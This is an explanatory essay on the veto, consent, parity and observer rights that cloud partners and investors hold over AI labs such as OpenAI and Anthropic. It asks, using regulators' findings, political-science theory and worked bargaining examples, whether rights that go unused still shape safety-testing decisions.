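# Unused veto and consent rights over AI labs, and whether they influence safety decisions

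## What control rights are and who holds them over AI labs

Control rights are powers, set out in a contract or a company's charter, to decide, block or influence what that company does. Founders and boards hold most of them, but at AI labs, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, outsiders hold some too. Training takes huge amounts of computing power and money, and the firms that supply these have asked for control rights in return. Often one firm, called a cloud partner, supplies both. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each sell computing power to a lab and invest in it.

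Most of these rights leave no public trace when they are used. Suppose a lab has finished training a model and its safety testers want six more weeks with it. The lab's contract with its cloud partner lets the partner sell each new model from the day the lab does. The lab's managers talk over the situation and give the testers two weeks. The partner never writes to the lab about the contract term, and nobody mentions it in public.

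The clause may have mattered a great deal if the managers cut the testing short because they expected the partner to object. That would be an anticipated reaction, a change in one party's choice because of how it expects another to respond. But the managers may never have thought of the clause, or they may have thought hard about the partner only because the lab cannot run without its data centres. In all three cases, outsiders see the same launch date and an unused right, meaning a right that is in force but that its holder has not, as far as anyone knows, formally invoked.

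The decision about the six weeks is a typical safety decision. The term covers a lab's choices to test, delay, restrict, withhold or release a model, as well as choices about the rules and people that govern those decisions, such as who runs the safety team or who can overrule it. It excludes pricing and marketing, although a right over the budget can indirectly affect safety if it limits the computing power available to testers.

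### The kinds of right

Roughly from strongest to weakest, with an invented example of each:

| Right | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent right (veto) | Stop a listed action by refusing to agree | The lab cannot sell itself unless an investor signs |
| Board seat | Vote on whatever comes before the board | An investor's director votes on next year's spending |
| Observer seat | Attend board meetings and read the papers, without a vote | A cloud executive hears the board debate a launch date |
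| Consultation right | Give a view before the lab decides | The lab must ask its partner about its product plans |
| Notice right | Learn of a decision | The lab tells its partner 30 days before a launch |
| Exclusivity | Be the only supplier or seller of something | The lab trains its models in one company's data centres only |
| Parity | Get terms as good as the lab gives itself or others | A new model reaches the partner's cloud on the day the lab releases it |
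| Conditional funding | Hold back the next payment if the lab misses a target | A second $1 billion arrives once revenue passes a set level |

The ranking works best for the top five rows. A veto holder can stop an action alone, while a single director can be outvoted. An observer can only attend meetings and read board papers, and the company can often suspend that access. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of US venture investors, publishes a template *Investors' Rights Agreement* for start-up deals. It lets a company exclude an observer from discussions that would expose trade secrets or put the company at a competitive disadvantage, or where the investor has a conflict of interest. Any of these grounds could apply to a cloud partner that trains rival models.

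US regulators already recognise investor influence that falls well short of a veto. The NVCA drafters warn that an observer seat can bring a foreign investment under national-security review, even if the investor does not control the company. So can involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the release of a "critical technology".

Exclusivity, parity and conditional funding rank lowest because they give the holder no voice in any particular decision. They fix the terms beforehand and leave the lab to work out the consequences of each choice. This can constrain a lab more than a right to be consulted. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for the lab Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The published contracts black out the targets. Even if nobody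 at Google objected to delaying a model, Anthropic's finance staff could see that a delay can push revenue back.

A right may also be valuable to someone who regularly waives it. The NVCA template gives large investors first refusal on new shares, in proportion to what they already own. A footnote says that investors often waive this right and negotiate the split instead, but it still calls the right a key term because it gives them a "negotiating position in future financings". Share sales are very different from model launches, but practitioners here describe a right that is useful mainly for bargaining.

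### Protective and participating rights

How much power a veto gives an investor depends on what it covers. A protective right covers exceptional events that could damage the holder's investment, such as a sale of the company or a new class of shares that would be paid out first. A participating right covers ordinary business, such as the annual budget or the appointment of managers. Under US accounting rules, a minority investor's participating rights, but not its protective rights, can stop the majority owner from counting the company as its own subsidiary.

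Purely protective vetoes would not normally cover ordinary business decisions, such as whether an AI lab gives testers another six weeks. But a veto over a merger or a change to the charter, though protective in form, can determine who makes the lab's safety decisions five years later.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what gets decided. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997 with a model of a boss, who has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate, who can only recommend one. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the boss finds out, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss does best to accept the recommendation, provided their interests are not too far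 apart. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the subordinate's choice prevails 72% of the time, even though only the boss has formal authority.

A cloud partner with a full veto over launches, but only a vague idea of what the safety tests found, would mostly approve what the lab proposed. Notice, consultation and observer rights don't let their holder block anything by themselves, but they keep the holder better informed and so can make a formal veto effective. A partner with no right over launches may still have plenty of real authority if the lab depends on its chips to serve customers.

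### Who holds rights over OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has worked with Microsoft since 2019. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion by late 2024, according to public figures collected by US Federal Trade Commission staff for *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from other backers, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

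SoftBank paid its share in three instalments of $10 billion, in April, July and October 2026. The Chinese business site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) that this took SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. Paying in stages makes funding conditional only if the investor has the right to withhold a payment, and the payment dates alone don't show whether SoftBank had that right.

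Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its backers. Amazon made the first of the cloud companies' larger investments, putting in about $8 billion in instalments from 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that a company filing from April 2026 valued that holding at roughly $74 billion, split between convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and non-voting preferred stock. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, is also a lender. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom takes up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent.

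Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, elected a majority of the board. Partners with non-voting shares have almost no say as shareholders, so any influence they have must come from contracts or from the business relationship itself. That relationship is large, with minimum commitments for cloud capacity of $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Of this, $121.3 billion is committed to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use, but only as the capacity is delivered.

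Even the list of parties is hard to complete from public documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. Only four of eighteen ties appear by name in both sets of filings. Akamai disclosed its deal with Anthropic, which has committed about $11.6 billion to the company, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai.

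### The FTC staff study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC compel companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it suspects no offence. In January 2024 the FTC used this power on Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies supplied material up to September 2024, and FTC staff published their study in January 2025, before any of the 2026 deals. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

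The orders required each company to explain its influence over its partner, including over the launch and discontinuation of products, and to list any governance rights that it had or "may exercise". That wording covers unused rights. The study contains almost nothing about safety decisions, but this is weak evidence that partners had no part in them, because none of the five sets of questions mentions safety.

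FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer. One partnership gave the cloud company input on a subject redacted in the published version. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff saw these rights as a potential way to influence the developers, but added that the rights "vary in the extent to which they have been exercised" and in how far they could affect daily operations.

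That last remark is the most relevant sentence in the study on unused rights. Staff had read the contracts and internal documents, and their remark implies that partners had used some rights less than others. But staff did not name the less-used rights or report whether a developer had ever changed course with one of them in mind.

Microsoft also held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When it gave up the seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would keep receiving information and promised regular stakeholder meetings to strengthen collaboration "across safety and security". The investor Reid Hoffman had earlier served on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years.

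Information was also shared at a lower level. Staff found that cloud partners could get model specifications and development methods, that one partner saw weekly revenue trends, and that at least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the other company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a partner with this much information has a fairly high *E*. It may know enough to have an opinion about a launch, but it could see revenue without seeing safety test results.

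### The parity term and staged releases

FTC staff wrote that the terms of at least one partnership effectively required parity between the models on the partner's cloud and those on the developer's own API, the interface through which outside programmers pay to use them. This is the finding closest to a safety decision. The developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or draw customers to its own API by offering substantially better models there. Timing seems to have mattered a good deal to at least one cloud company, which listed the kinds of parity it had sought, including features, pricing and marketing, and marked simultaneous availability as its "core ask".

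Cloud companies have a commercial reason to want parity terms, since customers will move to whichever provider gets a new model first. These terms complicate staged release, a safety practice in which a lab gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then widens access. A lab's own API suits an early stage because the lab runs it, can study misuse directly, and can cut off an account or withdraw the model within minutes. Under a strict parity term, the lab cannot open its own API first and add the partner's cloud a month later. It can launch on both together, which makes the early stage larger and puts part of the traffic on systems that another company operates. It can hold the model back until both are ready. Or it can ask the partner for an exception, which reveals its concern and gives the partner bargaining power.

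The term does not force a release. A lab can withhold its model from everyone, or delay it everywhere by the same six weeks, without breaking parity. In some cases the term might add caution, because a second company has to prepare for the launch and may run its own checks. The term's effect also depends heavily on wording that staff did not publish. The lab keeps most of its freedom to stage releases if a trial with fifty vetted testers does not count as a release, but otherwise the term heavily restricts its safety practice.

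A parity term also binds the lab from the day of signing, without anyone having to invoke it. The partner has a reason to act only after a breach. A lab that plans every launch around the term will never breach it, so the partner's right to complain will look unused throughout the contract.

### What the redactions hide, and two partial dissents

Staff combined or anonymised their findings to protect the companies' trade secrets, so "at least one partnership" could mean any of the three, and the published text doesn't tie the parity term to a particular lab. It also doesn't specify whether the same partner had both the consultation right and the advance notice. A partner with both would have been in a much stronger position. The contracts may also have changed since September 2024.

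Two of the FTC's commissioners voted to publish but objected to part of the text. Ferguson (2025), in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, welcomed what the study revealed about the partnerships but dissented from Section 5, where staff discussed possible effects on competition. Ferguson called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". The findings on consultation, notice and parity come from Section 4, which describes the terms, so the dissent does not dispute them. They are still subject to Ferguson's general caution that a quick study of three deals cannot support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves.

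In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared those concerns and described the evidence as "snapshots", but had no doubt that the three cloud companies play significant roles in shaping AI products. She also asked whether contracts between such companies might include design requirements that change consumer products in ways that restrict speech, a question staff had not pursued. Her concern was censorship, but such a clause could also require or prohibit particular safeguards in a model.

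## The view that an unused veto still shapes decisions

On one view of control rights, a veto, like a parity term, can affect a decision without anyone invoking it. The lab's managers know what the partner could block, so they don't propose it. The detailed arguments for this view come from research on governments, voters and managers.

Suppose again that a lab's safety testers ask for six more weeks, and that this time the partner has a contractual right to end a delay. The argument then runs in five steps:

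1. The right exists and covers the decision.
2. The people who set the launch date know about it.
3. They believe that the partner would use it if the delay went on long enough.
4. They estimate how long that is, say three weeks.
5. They give the testers three weeks, before anyone at the partner has heard of the request.

The partner sees a short delay that it can live with, and has nothing to object to.

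### Influence without a visible reversal

In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, the political scientist Carl Friedrich (1937) argued that most influence leaves no outward sign, because the people under it predict how others will react and adjust beforehand. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He gave the example of Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how far public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe could name only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change policy. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a given move, and by predicting this correctly they avoided having to reverse course.

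Friedrich also gave the example of Grey, the British foreign secretary, in the weeks before the First World War. Grey hesitated to make clear that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia, because he believed the public's reaction would force the cabinet to resign. Friedrich counted this as influence by Parliament and the public, "of the most fatal sort", although Grey was acting on a prediction. By the same reasoning, a lab could shorten its safety testing because it expects its cloud partner to object to a delay, even if the partner didn't intend this and never finds out.

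Friedrich's formal rule is more cautious than these examples suggest, because it starts from at least one visible reversal. If a person or group has made a government back down once, their influence probably extends to many surrounding decisions where nothing visible happened. The Venezuela dispute is therefore evidence for Friedrich's claim about everyday policy. A right that nobody has ever used provides no such reversal. One documented case of a partner making a lab back down would be much stronger evidence of influence, even if the partner never cited the contract.

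In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised Robert Dahl's study of politics in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl measured influence roughly by how often someone successfully initiated or vetoed a policy. By that test, a citizens' body called the CAC had almost no power, because it had neither initiated nor vetoed any of the proposals of the mayor, Richard Lee. But Dahl had also noticed that Lee was very good at estimating what the CAC would support. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the CAC might be "so powerful that Lee ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with".

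Bachrach and Baratz said only that this reading was as plausible as Dahl's, and they did not show that Lee had dropped any particular plan. Dahl had some evidence for his reading, since none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for his study had hinted at a secret group running the city. Bachrach and Baratz answered that people can dominate a city without forming a secret group, or even being conscious of their dominance, if nobody has ever seriously challenged their position.

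The "second face" in their title is power that keeps issues off the agenda. It operates through shared values and rules of procedure, and when it works best it leaves no specific decision to point to. When a manager at a lab cuts a testing request from six weeks to three, an email records the decision. After a few launches, though, the testers may learn that nobody gets more than three weeks and stop asking for more. The standard launch schedule then has a three-week slot for testing, which new staff treat as normal. Nobody thinks about the partner any more, even if its contract is the reason for the slot. This is the most far-reaching form of the view and the hardest to check. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), objected that the approach does not help empirical analysis.

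### Proposals written to avoid a veto

Later researchers modeled the idea to predict how far a proposal will move to avoid a veto. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters accept or reject. If they reject it, a fall-back budget set by law applies. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, so he or she proposes the largest budget that at least half of them will accept over the fall-back. The voters' power to reject a budget therefore limits its size even though they never have to use that power.

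How much this cap helps the voters depends on the fall-back. Suppose the voter whose support decides the result would ideally spend $100 million, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. With a fall-back of $80 million, this voter will accept anything up to $120 million. If the fall-back is $50 million, the limit rises to $150 million. The worse the fall-back is for this voter, the more spending the official can get approved. Romer and Rosenthal wrote mainly about the official's power, which comes from being the only one who can make a proposal.

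An investor with a veto over a lab's next share sale may know that the lab will run out of cash without the sale. The investor will then accept terms it would have refused from a richer lab. A veto is therefore worth little when using it would leave its holder worse off than accepting the proposal.

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews models that apply this reasoning to US presidents. In these models, Congress sends the president a bill, and a veto keeps the existing policy in place unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override. If each side knows exactly what the other wants, Congress never sends a bill that will fail, so there are no vetoes. Policy still ends up closer to the president's position than it would if Congress could act alone. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the power a veto gives can't be inferred from the number of vetoes.

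Presidents do veto bills, because Congress sometimes misjudges what they will accept. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* reports that presidents vetoed about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. The figure was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. The higher rate when the stakes were high and the two sides disagreed fits the models well.

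Counting vetoes can also make the power look larger than it is. Most of Grover Cleveland's 304 first-term vetoes blocked bills that gave benefits to individual veterans who did not qualify for them, and Cameron thinks these vetoes mattered little even taken together. Cameron also says the veto's overall effect on legislation is an open question, because every president has had a veto and so there is no president without one to compare them with. The evidence is much stronger on how Congress and presidents bargain over single bills.

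### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work at a lab. A delay of *d* weeks is worth 12*d* − *d*² to the lab, because early testing finds the most serious problems and later testing finds fewer while the lab loses sales. The lab does best with a delay of six weeks, which is worth 36. Its partner loses 3 for every week of delay and has a right to end the delay. If the partner uses that right, it loses *K* through legal fees, bad publicity and damage to the relationship. The partner therefore acts only if 3*d* is greater than *K*.

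If *K* is 9, the partner accepts a delay of at most three weeks, so the lab delays for three weeks and gains 27. If *K* is 24, the partner would accept eight weeks, so the lab takes the six it wanted. Outsiders see no veto in either case, but the right halved the testing time in the first case and had no effect in the second. The right affects the delay only if *K* is below 18, the partner's loss from a six-week delay.

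| Cost to the partner of using its right (*K*) | Longest delay it accepts | Delay the lab chooses | Lab's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 week | 1 week | 11 |
| 9 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 27 |
| 15 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 35 |
| 24 | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 36 |

Now suppose the lab can't tell whether *K* is 9 or 24. Three weeks brings 27 for certain. Six weeks brings 36 if *K* is 24, but if *K* is 9 the partner ends the delay and the lab gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that *K* is 24, six weeks is worth 36*p* on average, which beats three weeks only if *p* is above 27/36, or 75%. The lab therefore risks a veto only when the chance of one is below 25%.

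Because the lab is uncertain, even partners that would never have acted influence it. When *p* is 70%, the lab settles for three weeks, although the partner would most likely have tolerated six. If the lab had known that *K* was 24, it would have taken six.

Small concessions are also much less likely to end in a veto than large ones. If the two possible values of *K* are 15 and 24, the safe choice is five weeks, which is worth 35. The lab would risk the sixth week only if it were more than 97% sure that *K* was 24. But if the lower value is 3, the safe choice is a single week, and the lab would risk six if it were more than 31% sure that *K* was 24. Cameron and McCarty's review likewise predicts that presidential vetoes become more likely as the expected gap between the two sides grows. If unused rights do affect safety decisions, many of the effects could be small concessions, such as a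 week less testing, that the lab did not think worth risking a veto over.

A partner with a *K* of 24 would like the lab to believe its *K* is 9, since this saves three weeks of delay, worth 9 to the partner. Presidents have a similar incentive to mislead. In the models Cameron and McCarty describe, a president may threaten to veto a bill he would sign, and Congress may make larger concessions after a threat even though some threats are bluffs. A president may also veto a bill he prefers to the existing policy, to look tougher and get a better bill next time. Cameron reports that threats are extremely frequent when the president's opponents control Congress, and that they seem to work.

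Presidents' veto threats are often on the record, but a cloud executive can phone the lab and say that three weeks is the limit without mentioning the contract. The right would still count as unused, though the lab would no longer be guessing what the executive would accept. When a right goes unused, then, the lab may have been pressured directly or may have anticipated the objection on its own.

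### When the holder leaves the choice to the lab

The example assumes that the partner knows what a delay costs it. A less informed partner may act like the boss who approves a subordinate's choice for lack of a better one. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lists several conditions that make this more likely. The boss may have too many activities to study any of them properly, the decision may be urgent, or the boss may want a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. All three could apply to a cloud company that has hundreds of products and hears about a launch a few days beforehand.

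Aghion and Tirole also considered a boss who can stop a project only after it has started, and only at a cost. This boss steps in when the loss from the project exceeds the cost of stopping it, the same rule the partner follows in the worked example. The subordinate can decide minor matters freely but has to consider the boss's reaction on major ones.

They noted that intervention becomes harder if several bosses share authority and must all agree to use it. Suppose a lab has two cloud partners, one with a *K* of 9 and the other with a *K* of 24. If either partner can end the delay alone, the lab has to satisfy the stricter one and takes three weeks. If both must agree to end it, the lab can take six weeks. Adding partners may therefore give a lab more or less freedom, depending on how the contracts divide the rights.

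If a partner would approve whatever the lab proposed, the lab has no reason to cut its plans. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, formal authority can change a subordinate's behaviour even before there is a plan to approve, by affecting how hard the subordinate works to find the best option. The subordinate benefits from finding it only if the boss doesn't take over the decision, so the return on extra effort is (1 − *E*) × *b*, where *E* is the probability that the boss becomes informed and *b* is the subordinate's benefit from getting its preferred option. If *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that return falls by half, from 0.8*b* to 0.4*b*. Similarly, a lab that expects its partner to decide the launch date has less reason to pay for research into how much testing the model needs.

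Formal authority can also discourage a subordinate from sharing information. If an informed boss makes the decision, the subordinate gets on average only a share *β* of the benefit *b*. If the boss stays uninformed, the subordinate finds its preferred option with probability *e* and gets all of *b*. The subordinate is therefore better off keeping the boss uninformed whenever *β* is smaller than *e*. With a *β* of 0.5 and an *e* of 0.9, it will share as little as possible. But a subordinate whom the boss cannot overrule gains from a better-informed boss, who can suggest a useful option but can't impose it.

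A partner with its own security and testing staff might notice a danger that the lab had missed. But if the partner also has a veto, and the lab expects the two to disagree, the lab has a motive to show those staff less. The veto could then harm safety by limiting what the partner learns, even if it didn't change the launch date. The strength of this effect would depend on the notice and observer rights in the same contract, which oblige the lab to share some information.

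### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument holds only if the right covers the decision, the lab knows about the right and can roughly predict its use, the threat to use it is credible, and the lab and the holder of the right want different things. Any of these conditions can fail at an AI lab.

A purely protective right, such as a veto over a sale, does not cover safety decisions. Aghion and Tirole observed that ordinary shareholders have similarly narrow powers, with formal authority over mergers and the election of directors but very little else. A right can still have some effect on decisions it does not cover. A lab that will need an investor's signature for its next share sale has a reason not to quarrel with that investor about launch dates now. This effect is probably weaker than that of a direct veto, because the investor could only punish the lab by blocking a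 sale that the investor may well want.

A lab can also change its plans to avoid triggering a right. If an investor can block share sales above $1 billion, the lab might sell only $900 million of shares so that it doesn't need the investor's consent. The right would then have changed the lab's decisions, but mostly its financial ones. Whether this affects safety depends on what the money it didn't raise would have paid for.

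The researchers and product managers who argue over a launch date may never have read the partner's contract, but it can still guide them if the company's lawyers have built its terms into the launch checklist. Somebody at the lab must also estimate how much the partner will accept. A lab that takes *K* to be 9 when it is 24 gives up three weeks of testing for nothing, while a lab that overestimates *K* provokes a veto. The partner, in turn, must hear about a delay in time to object to it.

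Credibility may be the hardest condition to meet. Amazon has invested so much in Anthropic that it would lose a lot of money in a public fight that harmed the lab. A partner that overruled a lab on safety testing would also risk bad press and more attention from regulators. In the worked example, *K* could easily be above 18, and the lab would take its six weeks without worrying about a veto.

Cameron and McCarty mention an argument that US presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries kept to a norm of using the veto only to protect the Constitution. If that is true, Congress should have passed more bills that presidents disliked in that period than it did later, though the written power was the same. Similarly, a cloud partner that has never interfered with its lab may have lost much of the force of its veto. But *K* can also fall, because a partner has less to lose from a fight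 if it is already on bad terms with the lab or has begun to rely on its own models. The same clause might therefore have no effect in one year and a strong effect two years later.

An unused veto also affects decisions only if the lab and its partner want different things. Cameron calls the presidential veto irrelevant when the president supports the bill, and a partner may well support a safety delay because it sells the model to its own business customers and could lose some of them if the model turned out to be dangerous. Suppose that each week of testing costs the partner 3 in sales but saves it 4 in expected losses from a faulty launch. The partner then gains 1 from every week, so it has no reason to object to any of the six.

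In other cases, a lab might want to launch at once while its more cautious partner wants further tests. If the partner has a right to block the launch, the lab may add two weeks of testing to avoid a fight. The mechanism is the same, but here the unused veto makes the launch safer. Neither Friedrich's rule nor the bargaining models predict whether unused rights will make labs more or less careful, because that depends on which side is more cautious about the decision.

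## The view that these rights protect the investment and leave safety alone

On this view, most vetoes over AI labs cover share issues, sales of the company and changes to its charter, rather than safety decisions. They go unused because these events are rare. An unused veto has little effect on decisions it doesn't cover, so the lab's managers have no reason to think of these vetoes when they decide how long to test a model.

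### Why the rights look financial

Anyone who buys a minority stake in a private company risks having the majority change the terms later. Suppose an investor pays $2 billion for shares in a lab, on terms that repay this sum before other shareholders get anything if the lab is sold. The lab then issues $4 billion of new shares that are repaid before the first investor's. If a buyer later pays $5 billion for the lab, the new shareholders take $4 billion and the first investor recovers only $1 billion. A veto over new senior shares lets the investor prevent this, and the investor would want the same veto in a company that had nothing to do with AI.

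These rights are routine. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025), in *Contract Rights and Control*, call shareholder agreements "ubiquitous" in companies funded by venture capital or private equity. The NVCA says the most common subjects of its template agreement are access to information, the registration of shares for public sale, first claim on new shares, and promises about what the company will do after the deal. Only those promises are likely to affect a company's products.

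Some protections also go unused because the investment has gone well. Venture investors usually have a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders do, but Open Casebook's *Term Sheets* says that most of them don't want to use it. They hope the company will sell for so much that they earn more by converting to ordinary shares. Not every unused right like this carries hidden influence.

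Investors may also hold shares without voting rights, as Anthropic's partners mostly do. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology but did not control the company.

Even a partner with a relevant right may find it too costly to use. Microsoft has built its Copilot assistants, which depend heavily on OpenAI's models, into Windows, Bing and its office software. Its cost of using a right against OpenAI, *K* in the worked example, could therefore be very high.

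The last argument is that companies renegotiate terms that get in their way. If an exclusivity clause costs a lab $5 billion and is worth $2 billion to its partner, both gain if the lab pays the partner $3 billion to drop it. Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their agreements several times, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In 2019 only Microsoft could commercialise technology from the partnership, but from 2021 OpenAI could too. In January 2025, when OpenAI needed more computing power, Microsoft exchanged part of its exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity and let OpenAI build more capacity with others.

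The 2019 and 2021 agreements also gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. If the right had given Microsoft much hidden influence, Microsoft would probably have fought to keep it, but the published decision doesn't explain why it was dropped.

The arguments about standard terms and non-voting shares are fairly strong, but they apply only to rights that come with an investment. The parity term and the consultation rights that FTC staff found are commercial terms between a supplier and a customer. Even investors' consent rights can be broad. Morris James' *Chancery Enforces Preferred Stock Consent Rights* describes a hedge fund, Xerion, whose preferred shares in Red Leaf Resources gave it a veto over any change to "the business or business plan". Delaware's Court of Chancery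 granted Xerion partial summary judgment on its claims that Red Leaf had violated those rights. A similar clause at an AI lab might cover a decision to withhold a model that the business plan relied on.

The renegotiation argument is weaker for safety decisions than for computing power. A lab can spend months negotiating over data centres, but a request for six more weeks of testing may come up a few days before a launch. The lab may also have to pay for an exception. In the example, the partner wouldn't drop its clause for less than $2 billion, so the clause costs the lab money even though nobody enforces it. When Microsoft loosened its exclusivity in January 2025, it announced on the same day that OpenAI had made a large new commitment to Microsoft's cloud. The published decision doesn't show that OpenAI made the commitment in exchange for the looser terms.

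### Accounting rules

Accountants, regulators and judges often have to decide whether a minority investor's rights amount to control. Their tests use many of the same distinctions as this view, but not all of the tests support it.

Under the US accounting standard ASC 810, a minority investor's participating rights, but not its protective rights, can stop a majority owner from adding a company's assets, debts and revenue to the owner's accounts (consolidating the company). The participating rights must be substantive, but the investor need not have used them.

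Some vetoes that look important don't count as "substantive". The US guidance gives the example of a minority investor who can veto the annual budget of a mature business, where last year's budget, adjusted for inflation, applies if the two sides can't agree. Because such a business spends about the same every year, the veto makes little difference and accountants disregard it. The same clause would be far stronger at an AI lab whose spending on computing power doubles every year. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets, the power of a veto depends on what happens if the two sides can't agree.

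Under the international standard, IFRS 10, an investor has power over a company if its rights let it currently direct the activities that most affect the company's returns, even if it has never done so. The investor must also be able to use those rights in practice. A right can be non-substantive if a financial penalty would deter the holder from using it, or if the holder lacks the information needed to use it. These barriers roughly correspond to *K* being too high and the holder not knowing enough to act. But the standard's examples are concrete obstacles, and an accountant would find it much harder to show that a partner would hold back for fear of bad publicity.

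In its annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft used the equity method to account for its stake in OpenAI, recording its share of OpenAI's losses without consolidating the company. Investors generally use this method when they have significant influence over a company but don't control it. The accounts are therefore evidence that Microsoft's rights fell short of control, but not that it had no influence.

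### What the UK authority found

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy (its strategy and market behaviour), for example by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is full legal control.

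Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By 2023 it was too late for the CMA to review how Microsoft had gained that influence, so it examined whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not. It described Microsoft's vetoes as generally "typical financial investor protections" and found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. It also gave examples of OpenAI acting against Microsoft's interests, such as finding new investors and other suppliers of computing power.

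This is about as close as any regulator has come to endorsing the view that the rights are merely financial. But the CMA also found that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence, and some of its evidence concerned these same rights.

A footnote in the CMA's decision concerns OpenAI's plan to restructure as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use a right connected with the restructuring to gain influence over something else. The published version omits both the right and what Microsoft might have wanted to influence. The CMA classed the right as a financial investor protection, but added that the way Microsoft "may have used" it was consistent with a high degree of influence. The restructuring would also affect how OpenAI's nonprofit parent oversaw the business, including its safety decisions. This is the best evidence in the decision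 that a protective right can matter beyond its stated purpose, although the CMA said only that Microsoft may have used the right this way.

The two companies' commercial agreement also contained consent provisions. Both companies described these early in the investigation, but the authority later found "numerous instances" of something in their internal documents. The published text again omits what it was, though the examples that follow are partly readable. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its own product using OpenAI's public API. OpenAI also discussed a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content for it to go ahead.

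No outsider would have seen a veto in either case. OpenAI's approach to Microsoft over the first deal is consistent with taking its partner's likely reaction seriously, though the redactions make it impossible to tell how far the consent provisions were the reason. Both examples show that a partner's views could matter before a decision became public, but they concern product deals, so they are only indirect evidence about safety testing.

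Altman's dismissal gives some support to the view that formal rights were unimportant. Microsoft had no right to be consulted about it and learned of it less than an hour before the public did. It then helped bring Altman back by hiring him and offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, rather than through a veto. The CMA called Microsoft an influential actor in these events but not their driver.

OpenAI also told the authority early on that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. The decision doesn't mention safety work anywhere else, and the authority did not examine how OpenAI made decisions about safety. OpenAI's claim deserves some caution because, in the same submissions, it denied that Microsoft had even material influence, while Microsoft accepted that it did. OpenAI later changed its account and described several ways Microsoft could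 put pressure on it.

It also did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, because it could investigate that question only if there had been a change of control. It stressed that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no concerns.

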